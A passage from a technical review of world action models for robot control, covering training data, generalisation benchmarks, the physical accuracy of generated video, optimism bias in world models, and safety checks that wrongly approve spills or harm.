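Most web video shows people from an observer's viewpoint. Assran and colleagues took 69% of V-JEPA 2's training samples from third-person video and only 6% from first-person video. DROID's tripod cameras have a similar view, but a camera on a robot's wrist doesn't.

Web video is also edited. A cooking video may cut from the whole kitchen to a close-up of a pan, a change that no movement in the scene could cause. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) cleaned such footage to train VPP2, a world action model. They removed clips with sudden jumps, split the rest into pieces of 1 to 12 seconds, and dropped first-person clips in which the view moved too much. They kept only clips whose first frame shows the target object and the hand or gripper that will move it.

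The difference between hands and grippers matters too. Guo and colleagues tested Wan2.1, the web-trained generator that both VPP2 and DreamZero build on, with 50 instructions for a human hand and 50 for a robot. According to an automatic judge, the generated video followed the instruction in 32% of the human cases and 4% of the robot cases. After further training on manipulation videos of people and more than 20 kinds of robot, the scores rose to 80% and 90%. This training used no robot commands, so video alone can close much of the gap if it includes plenty of robot footage.

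### From the robot recordings to the place of use

In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shortage of action data can limit performance. They trained AoE, an inverse dynamics model, on up to 9,637 hours of robot recordings. They then gave it recorded videos of simulated LIBERO tasks absent from its training data, and had the simulated robot carry out the commands the model inferred.

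The inferred commands completed 1.7% of the tasks with 500 hours of training data and 57.0% with about 9,500 hours, while the error in the gripper's position fell from 12.6 to 3.6 pixels. The commands were inferred from videos of what really happened, so even a perfect video generator would have been nearly useless with the 500-hour model.

Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero, which had 500 hours of robot recordings, achieved 39.5% task progress on unseen tasks. But it ran on the same type of robot that had produced those recordings, while AoE had to work in an unfamiliar environment. The amount of action data a robot needs therefore depends heavily on how closely its environment resembles the one in the recordings.

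### Camera positions and coordinate axes

V-JEPA 2-AC represents actions as movements along three axes, but it doesn't receive the camera's position, so it has to infer from the image which way each axis points. The same movement shifts the gripper left in the image when the camera is on one side of the table and right when the camera is on the other.

Suppose the target is 10 centimetres away and the model misjudges the direction of the axes by 30 degrees. A 10-centimetre move then leaves the gripper 2 × 10 × sin(15°) ≈ 5.2 centimetres from the target. A second move, planned from a new picture, brings it to about 2.7 centimetres away. Replanning can therefore correct the error in open space, but a gripper that approaches a cup from the wrong angle may knock it over first. With an error of 60 degrees, each move would leave the gripper as far from the target as before.

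Assran and colleagues chose the camera position by hand, so their zero-shot results apply to new rooms but not to arbitrary camera positions within them.

AoE does not have to guess the axes. It predicts where the gripper starts and ends in the image, how its depth and orientation change, and whether it opens or closes. Software then uses the camera's known position and properties to convert these predictions into a robot movement. Zhao and colleagues compared this design with one that directly predicts three-dimensional poses in the environment's coordinates.

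| Output of the inverse dynamics model | Training loss | Error on held-out data | Success on unseen tasks | Success after ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in the image | 0.047 | 0.070 | 29.2% | 37.8% |
| Three-dimensional pose | 0.026 | 0.146 | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The pose model fitted its training data better, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to it memorising each environment's coordinate system. Predicting movement in the image is a well-supported remedy for unfamiliar coordinates, but it needs a calibrated camera and fails when something blocks the view or the gripper leaves the picture for long.

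Combining data from several robots causes a similar problem, because a movement to the left may be positive x in one dataset and negative y in another. Guo and colleagues convert every gripper pose T to a shared coordinate system by computing A × T × B, where A aligns the robots' workspaces and B aligns the grippers' own axes. This is a sensible precaution, but no experiment isolates its effect.

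### Lighting, layout and starting pose

The benchmark paper *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests policies on LIBERO tasks under seven kinds of change. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark to compare VLAs with world action models. The table gives success rates for two models of each type.

| Change | π0.5 (VLA) | X-VLA (VLA) | Cosmos Policy (WAM) | GE-Act (WAM) |
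|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| Camera position | 75.4% | 23.4% | 75.8% | 60.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 77.5% | 89.7% | 63.3% | 77.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 85.6% | 75.7% | 81.7% | 77.4% |
| Lighting | 96.9% | 88.2% | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| Background | 94.6% | 96.0% | 88.9% | 86.0% |
| Image noise | 89.7% | 62.7% | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| Object layout | 85.7% | 71.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
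| All changed tasks | 85.7% | 71.4% | 82.2% | 80.3% |

New lighting hardly affected the two world action models, but a new camera position or starting pose lowered their success by 17 to 35 points. LingBot-VA, another world action model, had the same weakness on a benchmark for two-armed robots. Its success rate was 92.1% in the original scenes and 89.0% under new lighting, but 28.9% with a moved camera and 36.2% with a new starting pose. On the same benchmark, π0.5 had a lower overall success rate than LingBot-VA (58.6% against 74.2%) but a higher one with a moved camera (45.6% against 28.9%).

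We would expect this pattern if models learn about appearance from video and about commands from robot recordings. Web video shows kitchens in many kinds of light, but it can't show which command will bring the gripper to the cup from an unfamiliar pose. VLAs also struggle with these changes, so the weakness isn't specific to models built on video generators.

Scores on reworded instructions should be read with caution, because a policy that recognises the task from the scene performs just as well when the wording changes. *LIBERO-Plus* finds that almost all the VLAs it tests ignore the instruction.

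Zhang and colleagues point out that π0.5 trained on varied robot and web data, while Cosmos Policy fine-tuned a video generator directly on the benchmark's demonstrations. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of model type from the effect of the amount of robot data. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; not the Stanford project of the same name) found that world action models did better than VLAs in the conditions they had trained on but worse outside them, and that enough varied pretraining could make up for either type's weakness. Newer world action models have overtaken π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. *Flex-π* (2026) reports 88.6% and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, though *ΔWAM* still has trouble with changes of viewpoint.

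Differences of a few points mean little here, because the same model can score very differently in different papers. For the VLA π0, Zhang and colleagues list 53.6% from an earlier study and 69.4% from their own run. With a moved camera, the figures are 13.8% and 61.0%. LingBot-VA scores 69.5% in one paper and 35.1% in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who trained it themselves.

### New tasks

A robot can fail at an unfamiliar task because the model predicts the wrong video or because it derives the wrong commands from a correct one. Zhao and colleagues separated these causes by keeping AoE fixed and changing only the video it received.

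| Source of the commands | Success on unseen LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|
| Recorded commands, replayed | 72.3% |
| AoE, from recorded video | 57.0% |
| AoE, from video generated by Wan2.2 | 0.3% |
| AoE, from video generated by Wan2.2 after training with the VITA loss | 47.0% |

Inferring the commands lowered performance by about 15 points, and replacing recorded video with generated video eliminated nearly all of what remained. The generated videos often showed a flat gripper, impossible finger positions or objects that weren't in the scene. Even with 50 tries per task, only 4.6% of the tasks succeeded at least once.

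The VITA loss corrects this by training the generator through AoE, whose weights stay fixed:

loss = ‖f(now, generated) − f(now, recorded)‖² + ‖f(now, generated) − f*‖²

Here f is AoE's output for a pair of frames, and f* is the correct output according to the recorded command. A gripper that is a few pixels out of place changes f considerably, while a wall of the wrong colour hardly changes it and so adds little to the loss. Zhao and colleagues add this loss to the usual video loss, which covers the whole image.

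With VITA, success rose from 0.3% to 47.0%, only ten points below the result with recorded video. A second generator, Cosmos, improved from 0.4% to 51.7%. The robot recordings evidently contained enough information about the gripper, but ordinary video training had not made the generators depict it accurately. We can attribute the loss of knowledge to the generated frames only because AoE was trained on 9,637 hours of action data. With the 500-hour version, most of the loss would have come from inferring the commands.

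The same AoE trained the generators and then controlled the robot, so the generators may have overfit to it. World action models that produce their own actions are a stricter test of VITA, and its effect on them was smaller.

### New combinations of familiar tasks

A policy may learn to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put a bowl on a cabinet, yet fail to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*, Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested policies on new combinations like this one.

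| Policy | Familiar LIBERO tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 96.9% | 26.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 9.4% |
| DiT4DiT | 98.6% | 6.4% |
| Policy by Mishra and colleagues | 94.3% | 55.7% |
| The same, with guidance | 94.0% | 59.4% |

The three policies between π0.5 and the new policy build on video generators, which can often depict combinations absent from their training data, but that ability didn't carry over to the robot's actions. In one example, the network predicted a correct video of the new combination, but the robot followed a path learned for a familiar task. In another, the predicted video was wrong, but the robot succeeded with a memorised movement. DreamZero's movements, by contrast, closely matched its videos even when it failed.

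Mishra and colleagues measured the ratio of the weight the action network gives to predicted frames to the weight it gives to the current frame. The ratio was higher in successful attempts. It rose when the robot had to choose an object or destination and fell during grasping, when the current image matters most. Their guidance method increases the influence of the instruction and the predicted video when the ratio is high. This also increases the influence of wrong predictions, and the method slightly lowered success on the longest familiar tasks.

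Guidance added less than four points in simulation, so most of the improvement came from the policy's design, which was the best of many that Mishra and colleagues tried. On a real two-armed robot, the policy succeeded in 43 of 60 trials without guidance and 50 with it, while π0.5 succeeded in 33. The advantage over π0.5 is convincing, but the gain from guidance could be due to chance.

### How fine-tuning narrows a model

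Part of the problem is that a small set of demonstrations can overwrite what a network learned from a large one. One precaution is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of new ones. Mishra and colleagues compared LoRA, which trained 2% to 6% of the parameters, with training the whole video network. Full training could fit the familiar tasks closely, but LoRA gave the best results on new combinations. *Most of the Way There* (2026) applies the same principle to a 33-billion-parameter video generator, training about 0.34% of its parameters on 65 hours of video from two kinds of robot.

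VLAs can also lose general abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about the objects in an image, and 0.04% after training only on robot recordings. Mixing in an equal amount of general data didn't prevent the decline. A score near zero on yes-or-no questions probably means that the model no longer answered properly, so it doesn't prove that it had stopped recognising objects.

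Other evidence suggests that VLAs keep much of their knowledge when they learn new tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that they often forget nothing if training also replays about 2% of the old data. Even when performance on old tasks fell, the networks still contained useful information about them.

When world action models learn new tasks, their actions on old tasks seem to degrade before their video predictions do. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026), models trained on successive groups of tasks still generated plausible videos of the old tasks, but their actions failed. The paper proposes having the model generate its own videos and actions for the old tasks and train on them along with the new data. With corrections for errors in the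 generated material, this reduced forgetting by more than 90% in simulation and on five real tasks.

### How VPP2 tries to keep the generator's breadth

Guo and colleagues give two reasons why world action models predict the wrong movements in unfamiliar scenes. Developers of video generators aim for attractive footage more than for precise manipulation, and adding an action network can then damage what the generator has learned. VPP2's training has three stages intended to avoid both problems:

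1. The video network trains on complete subtasks, such as picking up a cup, with frames from beginning to end. Detailed captions name the hand or gripper, the object and the way it moves.
2. The network then learns to predict fixed periods, eight seconds for robots, in a single step of about 0.12 seconds.
3. A new action network learns to produce two seconds of actions from the predicted video. Early in this stage, the video network's original weights stay frozen and only small LoRA additions change.

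Guo and colleagues' results directly support using complete subtasks. A version they trained on fixed periods from the start produced videos that followed robot instructions in 42% of cases, compared with 90% for VPP2. They didn't test the freezing separately, so its contribution is unknown.

On a real two-armed ALOHA robot, VPP2 averaged 58.5% success on tasks it hadn't trained on, across ten categories. π0.5 averaged 40.0% and Fast-WAM 20.5%, although both had trained on the same ALOHA recordings and Fast-WAM used an equally large generator. This is good evidence that VPP2's training helps with new tasks, but not that it transfers to a new robot, because the training data included ALOHA.

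VPP2 also reached 63.9% on the new combinations that Mishra and colleagues used, but scene changes still hurt its performance badly. On one part of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, its success rate fell from 46.4% to 12.6% when the lighting, background and clutter varied. The success rate of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, fell only from 32.7% to 28.3%. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in 31.0% of tasks with unfamiliar instructions, compared with 4.1% for VPP2. VPP2 was much better at precise movements, with a success rate of 35.2% against 4.0%, and it did better on average.

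These results suggest combining a general model's understanding of instructions with a video-trained model's physical skill. Guo and colleagues tested this by having a vision-language model divide tasks into steps, which a version of VPP2 trained on such steps then carried out. The success rate on five groups of RoboDojo tasks rose from 27.6% to 57.6%.

### Remedies tested on LIBERO-Plus

Three methods try to make world action models more robust without collecting demonstrations under the new conditions.

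| Method | Original policy | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster-WAM | Fast-WAM | 51.5% | 78.3% |
| Robust-WAM | Fast-WAM | 49.7% | 58.9% |
| Robust-WAM | GE-Act | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| VITA | Fast-WAM | 51.5% | 55.9% |
| VITA | LingBot-VA | 35.1% | 47.2% |

The largest gain, 27 points, came from *Faster-WAM*, which shrinks the action network to a single layer that draws on every layer of the video network. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that a deep action network can memorise a small set of demonstrations instead of relying on the video network. The single layer receives the instruction and the robot's joint positions only through the video network, which leaves it fewer ways to bypass that network. The policy did slightly better than Fast-WAM on the original LIBERO tasks, 98.3% against 97.6%, and took 52 milliseconds per chunk of actions instead of 196. Faster-WAM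 also changes other parts of the design, so the 27-point gain can't be credited to the smaller network alone.

Most generators represent video in a format that has to preserve enough detail to rebuild every pixel, including textures and shadows that don't matter for the action. To address this, *Robust-WAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds extra inputs to the action network and trains the corresponding outputs to match DINOv3's features of the true future frames. These features respond less to lighting and texture. The original and modified policies were trained on the same data for the same time, so the comparison isolates the method's effect well. The gain was much larger for Fast-WAM than for GE-Act, which was already fairly robust.

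VITA raised Fast-WAM's score by about 20 points with new backgrounds and layouts, but lowered it with image noise and new camera positions. AoE, the network that guides the training, has a similar weakness. Under image noise, it completed none of the tasks, even when working from recorded video.

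## Does a realistic prediction mean a correct one?

A predicted video can look realistic, obey the laws of physics or show a movement that a robot can use, but none of these guarantees the others. A sharp clip may show a cup rising while the fingers only touch its side. A clip of a gripper knocking the cup off the table may be physically correct but a bad plan for picking the cup up. A blurred clip may still show exactly where the gripper has to go.

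### Carrying out generated videos

*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) tests whether a simulated robot can carry out the movements in generated videos. A video generator receives a picture of a scene and an instruction, and produces a clip of a human hand or a robot arm doing the task. If the clip shows a hand, software estimates the hand's 3D pose and places the robot's gripper midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger. If it shows a robot arm, an inverse dynamics model infers the joint movements from neighbouring frames. A simulated Franka arm then repeats the movement in a reconstruction of the scene. To succeed, the arm has to complete every stage of the task, such as touching, lifting and placing the object.

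The table compares results for robot videos with scores from PAI-Bench, a separate benchmark that rates how plausible a clip looks. Each success rate comes from ten arrangements of the objects.

| Video generator | Plausibility (of 100) | Pick up object | Press button | Put on plate | Put in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 98.0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Wan2.2 | 96.3 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
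| Veo 3.1 | 96.3 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Wan2.6 | 99.5 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Fine-tuning on 50 robot recordings per task made the Cosmos videos far more useful, but their plausibility score rose by only one point. Videos of human hands worked better, probably because web video contains many more hands than robot arms. Plausibility predicted success poorly for the human-hand videos too. Wan2.2 had the highest plausibility score, 98.3, but the robot never opened the drawer using its videos. With videos from Wan2.6, which scored 97.3, the robot opened the drawer in 80% of attempts.

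Errors in converting video to actions explain little of this. When the same software processed videos of real, successful attempts, the simulated arm repeated 97.1% of the human attempts and 95.7% of the robot attempts. The causes of failure were usually visible in the generated clips. In one, the fingers touched an object without gripping it, and the object rose anyway. In another, the instruction was to open a drawer, but the hand moved as if closing it. Some robot arms bent in ways their joints don't allow, so the gripper seemed to reach the object in the video but missed it in the simulator.

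### Do video generators learn physical laws?

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, studied this by training video models on simple shapes moving and colliding in a two-dimensional simulator. The simulator followed laws such as inertia and conservation of energy exactly and could produce as much training video as they wanted. The models predicted perfectly in situations like those in training. Larger models and more data helped with new combinations of familiar elements, but the models failed outside the range of the training data.

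The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. When training examples resembled the new case in different ways, Kang and colleagues found that colour had the most influence on which one the models copied, followed by size, velocity and shape. That order is unhelpful for robot control, because a cup's colour doesn't affect how it slides.

A newer test measures physical behaviour in the output of commercial and open video generators. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight generators 40 tasks from mechanics, optics, fluids, heat and electromagnetism. The tests use ratios, so they don't need to know the scale or speed of the video. For example, a pendulum four times as long as another should take twice as long per swing. The error and score for this test are

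error = |(T₁/T₂)² / (L₁/L₂) − 1|

score = 1 / (1 + error/0.2)

where T is the time per swing and L is the length. If both pendulums in a video take the same time, the error is |1/4 − 1| = 0.75 and the score is 0.21 out of 1.

The best generator, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 out of 100. Wan2.2, the base for several of the world action models described earlier, averaged 35.66. All eight generators did well at showing water settle to the same level in connected vessels but badly at free fall, where the distance fallen should grow with the square of the time. Every free-fall clip passed an automatic check for visual consistency, but the average score was 26.61. That score includes up to 15 points for consistency, so the physics alone scored about 14 to 17 out of 100.

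The measurements seem sound, because animations that followed the correct laws scored 97.53 on average. The evaluator ranked two generated videos the same way as a human judge in 52% of cases. Two human judges agreed with each other in only 57%, so people can't judge these videos very reliably either.

Robot scenes show a similar gap. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of video and robot world models in *MiraBench*. Happy Horse, a closed video generator from Alibaba, scored 92.0 out of 100 for keeping an object's shape, size and material consistent but 12.7 for making it move according to simple physical rules. No model scored above 25.5 on the physical rules.

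The survey *World Models* (2026) attributes such errors to the way video generators learn. They pick up regularities that usually agree with physics, such as objects falling downwards, but nothing in them enforces physical laws. The survey leaves open whether passive video can ever be enough to learn an environment's true dynamics. The errors are also hard to detect automatically. An ordinary simulator can report a cup's position at any moment, but *From Generation to Simulation* found that only 6 of 163 papers presenting world models provided a way to query objects' states or physical parameters.

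### Why a model may always predict success

Robot datasets contain mostly successful attempts, as *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) points out. In DROID, successes outnumber failures by nearly five to one. If almost every recording shows the gripper closing around a cup and lifting it, a model can predict the lift from the opening scene alone. It may then predict a lift even when the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of the cup. Yang and colleagues call this tendency to predict success for actions that should fail "optimism bias".

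Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof that training doesn't have to prevent this. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action, π(x), in situation x. For any model f(x, a) that predicts an outcome from the situation and the action, we can define another that ignores the action:

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The two models make identical predictions for every recorded example, so they have the same training loss. The data therefore give no reason to prefer the model that uses the action, which is another instance of the positivity problem.

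This changes when the data also include a failed action from the same situation. As with the door that opens only when pushed, a model that ignores the action can do no better than give each outcome a 50% chance. Its loss is then at least log 2 per example, and it can go lower only by using the action. The proof doesn't show that real networks ignore actions, and a network may learn about untried actions from similar situations.

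Measurements suggest that many models have this bias. Yang and colleagues altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. They then measured how often each model's prediction showed the failure. DreamDojo, a robot world model with two billion parameters, predicted the failure in 48.7% of cases. After further training on demonstrations from the GR-1 humanoid, it did so in only 23.1%, although its completion rate for normal actions rose from 14% to 92%. A version of the original model with seven times as many parameters predicted the failure in only 12.8% of cases.

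These percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 cases per model, so the differences are uncertain. The original DreamDojo also rarely completed a task even with normal actions, so the altered action may not have caused some of the failures it predicted.

*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with the true motion of objects in simulations that included many failed grasps. The baseline repeated the first frame, as if nothing moved. The best of five pretrained models had an error in object motion only 10.4% lower than this baseline, and two models did worse than the baseline. One of the five, Cosmos3 Nano, had an error 38% below the baseline for the gripper but only 3% below it for the object. It had learned a good deal about how commands move the arm but very little about how the arm affects the object.

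A model trained on successes can still generate realistic failures, though. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes Prophet, a world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from one dataset. It still generated clips in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after contact. These examples were selected, so they show that such a model can predict failure but not how reliably.

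### Adding failures to the training data

Xu and colleagues altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and trained existing models on the results. In simulation, they used Cosmos Policy, which predicts both what will happen and how likely an attempt is to succeed. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it predicted success for 80% of failing actions after ordinary fine-tuning, and for 30% after also training on the altered attempts.

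A model could achieve this just by predicting failure more often, so they also tested how well it separated successes from failures. The chance that it rated a random success above a random failure rose from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 74%. However, the model also predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%. On another group of tasks, LIBERO-10, it predicted success for only 2.5% of failing actions, but it predicted failure for almost all actions, including 99% of the successful ones.

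Training on 140 failures from altered demonstrations produced a much larger gap between the predicted values of successes and failures (0.124) than training on 140 of the policy's own failures (0.014). An altered demonstration stays identical to the original up to a chosen moment, which may make the effect of the action easier to learn. But the two sets also differed in the kinds and timing of failure, so this explanation isn't certain.

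A repeat of the experiment used a different world model and a real Franka arm moving a cup. The model trained only on successful attempts predicted outcomes resembling success for 27 of 30 failing action sequences. Adding 90 failed attempts and 24 altered but successful ones to the training data reduced this to 10 of 30. These counts come from comparing features of the predicted image with those of recorded outcomes. People who judged some of the videos without knowing which model had produced them also found fewer false successes from the model trained with the added attempts.

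Better predictions of failure have not yet produced better control. Across the four LIBERO task groups, the robot succeeded in 96.8% of attempts after ordinary fine-tuning and 96.6% after training with failures. Using the improved model to choose among several proposed actions gave no clear benefit. In RoboCasa, a simulated set of household tasks, one version of training with failures reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Cosmos Policy also learns to produce actions, so it may have been imitating the failed ones. When Xu and colleagues stopped it from learning those actions, success rose slightly, to 20 of 30.

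Zhao and colleagues generated failures on a much larger scale. They shifted or rotated simulated grasps, or changed when the gripper closed, and recorded about 62,000 successful and failed attempts. Training Cosmos3 Nano on part of this collection reduced its error in object motion by 25%. Adding two losses, which emphasise the area around the contact and track points on the object's surface, brought the reduction to 28%. The reduction was 35% for objects that weren't in this training data.

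The same data made DreamDojo's predictions of object motion worse, raising the error from 9.6 to 11.8 pixels, so failure data doesn't help every model. Failed grasps taught Cosmos3 Nano how objects move when the gripper bumps them, and successful grasps taught it how a held object stays in place. The simulated training also made its predictions slightly more similar to real robot videos, but similar images are weak evidence that the predicted contact is correct.

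### How a planner exploits model errors

A planner makes prediction errors more dangerous because its optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically (Wang, Zhang et al., *Towards Safe World Models*, 2026).

Suppose a planner compares 800 moves, as V-JEPA 2-AC does in each round of its search, and every move would leave the gripper 5 centimetres from its target. The model's estimates of that distance have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The lowest of 800 such errors is about −3.2 centimetres on average, so the planner chooses a move that appears to end about 1.8 centimetres from the target but would actually end 5 centimetres away.

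In this case the planner loses nothing, because no better move exists. Now suppose one of the 800 moves would end 3 centimetres away. Its estimate is usually close to 3, but the lowest estimate among the 799 worse moves is usually lower. The planner picks the good move only about 13% of the time. If it chose between the good move and only seven of the worse ones, it would pick the good one about 71% of the time. This helps explain why a world model can do better at choosing from a short list of sensible proposals than at searching freely, as it did in *CriticJEPA*. The short list only helps if it contains a good move.

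Real errors are rarely independent. If the model judges every move to end 2 centimetres too close, the ranking doesn't change and the planner still finds the best one. More generally, if any two errors have the same correlation ρ, the expected advantage of the luckiest move shrinks to

3.2 × s × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, this is 1.6s, and the planner in the example finds the good move about 78% of the time.

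Correlated errors are harmful when they affect only one group of moves. Suppose the model predicts a successful grasp whenever the gripper closes slightly to the left of the cup. Moves that end there will all look good, so the planner will concentrate its next round of samples around them. Averaging the best ten, as V-JEPA 2-AC's planner does, cancels independent errors but not an error that all ten share.

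Replanning limits the damage from prediction errors if they vary from one step to the next, because they partly cancel out. If the model makes the same mistake each time, the robot may repeat the same bad grasp.

Limits on the size of each action, like the one on V-JEPA 2-AC's moves, exclude large moves that are rare in the model's training data, where its predictions are likely to be worst. But they can't exclude every bad action, since a grasp can fail when the gripper is only a centimetre out of place.

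### When the features leave something out

Models such as V-JEPA 2 avoid unrealistic images by predicting features instead, but those features may lack a physical quantity that the planner needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) calls this "physical representation laziness". The features still vary between images, unlike in the collapse described earlier, but they don't vary with that quantity.

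They demonstrated this with LeWorldModel and two simulated balls. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while a red ball moves only when the planner acts on it. The planner has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. After training, the distance between the features of two images had a correlation of 0.40 with the change in the white ball's position. Its correlation with the change in the red ball's position was about zero, so moving the red ball barely changed the planner's cost.

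The planner succeeded in 1.1% of trials with targets four steps away. Zhu and colleagues then added a small network during training to estimate the balls' positions and sizes from the features. This forced the encoder to include them, and success rose to 92.4%. They removed the network after training, so planning took no extra computation.

The effect was much smaller on four standard simulated tasks, where success rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. A near-zero correlation also doesn't prove that the information is missing. On one of those tasks, moving a cube, the correlation was close to zero but the original planner still succeeded in 66.4% of trials. In Singh's TwoRoom study, the features contained the dot's position even though the distance between features was misleading.

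Zhu and colleagues used exact positions from the simulator and didn't test the method on real robots. They suggest that object-detection software could supply the positions in real video. That would work for a cup's location but not for its weight or the force of a grip.

### What feedback can and can't correct

Still, a robot may not need perfect predictions if it keeps checking the results, as robots controlled by V-JEPA 2-AC and DreamZero do. A model that gets the direction of the next move roughly right may be enough for reaching across an open table.

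New images can't help if the encoder's features leave out the relevant quantity, because the features of each new image will lack it too. The controller may also be too slow, since V-JEPA 2-AC takes several seconds to choose each move and a cup can tip over in less than a second.

Some results are also irreversible. If a gripper misses a cup, the robot can try again, but it can't put spilled coffee back or repair a broken glass. Suppose each attempt to pick up a full cup has an 80% chance of success, a 15% chance of a harmless miss and a 5% chance of a spill. If the robot retries after every miss, it will eventually succeed in 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 94% of cases. The other 6% end with a spill. More retries can't reduce that number, so the robot has to predict the spill before it moves.

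## What are the safety implications of learning dynamics mostly by watching?

A robot can avoid spilling a drink only if its model predicts the spill before the robot moves. Models that learn mostly by watching may fail at this, because both web video and robot recordings show many more normal outcomes than failures. A safety check built on the same model can have the same gaps. Experiments have already shown models failing to predict harm and safety checks approving unsafe actions. Three other dangers, which concern the robot's body, tampering and hasty deployment, are supported mainly by argument.

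### Harms missing from the data

People who record robot data try not to break things or hurt anyone, so DROID's unsuccessful attempts presumably include far more missed grasps than shattered glasses. Rare accidents would be hard to capture even without such care. If one attempt in 100,000 crushed a finger, a dataset of DROID's size would have about a 40% chance of containing no example.

Web video shows more accidents, but people cause them. Developers may also filter out many of them, for example by keeping only scenes that resemble existing datasets, as V-JEPA 2's developers did. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that Google removes unsafe content from the training data of its video generator, Veo.

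A model trained without examples of an accident may predict a harmless outcome instead. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car. The world model learned from images and steering commands, but none of the training runs entered one dangerous area. When the model had to predict a drive into that area, the car in the predicted images jumped back to a safe place. A planner that relied on this prediction could drive the car into the dangerous area.

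*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drift in four simulated control tasks, using the architecture of Dreamer, a family of world models that compress camera images into a small internal state. Predictions that began in unfamiliar states tended to move towards familiar ones, even when the real system went elsewhere. If the agent usually did well in those familiar states, the model also overestimated future rewards. The paper did not test JEPA models, which may or may not drift in the same way.

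Missing data can also make a safety check too strict. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model for another simulated car on data with no right turns. The resulting safety check rejected situations in which a right turn would have avoided the obstacle.

### The predictive safety illusion

A world model can also serve as a safety checker. It predicts the result of a proposed action, and a classifier judges whether that result is dangerous. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but wrong prediction that makes a dangerous action look safe. Such a checker can be worse than none if people trust it and drop other precautions.

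*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports false approvals on a real Franka arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used both an ordinary camera and a thermal camera succeeded every time, but one that used only the ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials.

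In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice. The camera-only model could recognise a spill once it had happened, but the images didn't show whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the model had predicted less than a 20% chance of spilling. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once in the experiment.

Kim and colleagues trained these models on robot recordings, so the experiments don't measure the effect of web video. But even a million hours of ordinary video wouldn't show the temperature of the wax or the contents of the bottle either. Both are hidden, like the lock on the door in the earlier example.

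Overall accuracy can hide the problem. In the wax task, a simple classifier labelled 87% of the camera images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 63% when Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe images equal weight. Guessing would score 50% on that measure.

### What is safe for a human body

Most web footage shows human bodies, and a movement that is safe for a person may be dangerous for a robot. Suppose someone reaches past a child for a cup, and their forearm moves at half a metre per second with an effective mass of 2 kilograms. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², is 0.25 joules. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms has 1.25 joules at the same speed, five times as much. The person would also stop if they felt a touch, while a robot without suitable sensors might keep pushing. The robot's elbow may also stick out further and sweep through space that the person's arm left clear. A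 model that learned from the footage could therefore predict that a movement is harmless when the robot would hurt the child.

This chain is an argument, but one experiment comes close to testing it. Nakamura and colleagues trained a policy on 100 demonstrations in which an operator lifted a bag of sweets by its closed end. They had sealed the bag on the inside, so nothing could fall out. When the robot did the same with an unsealed bag, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. The camera didn't show the seal that made the demonstrations safe. In human video, a person's soft skin or sense of touch could also make an action safe without showing on camera.

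### Tampering with web video

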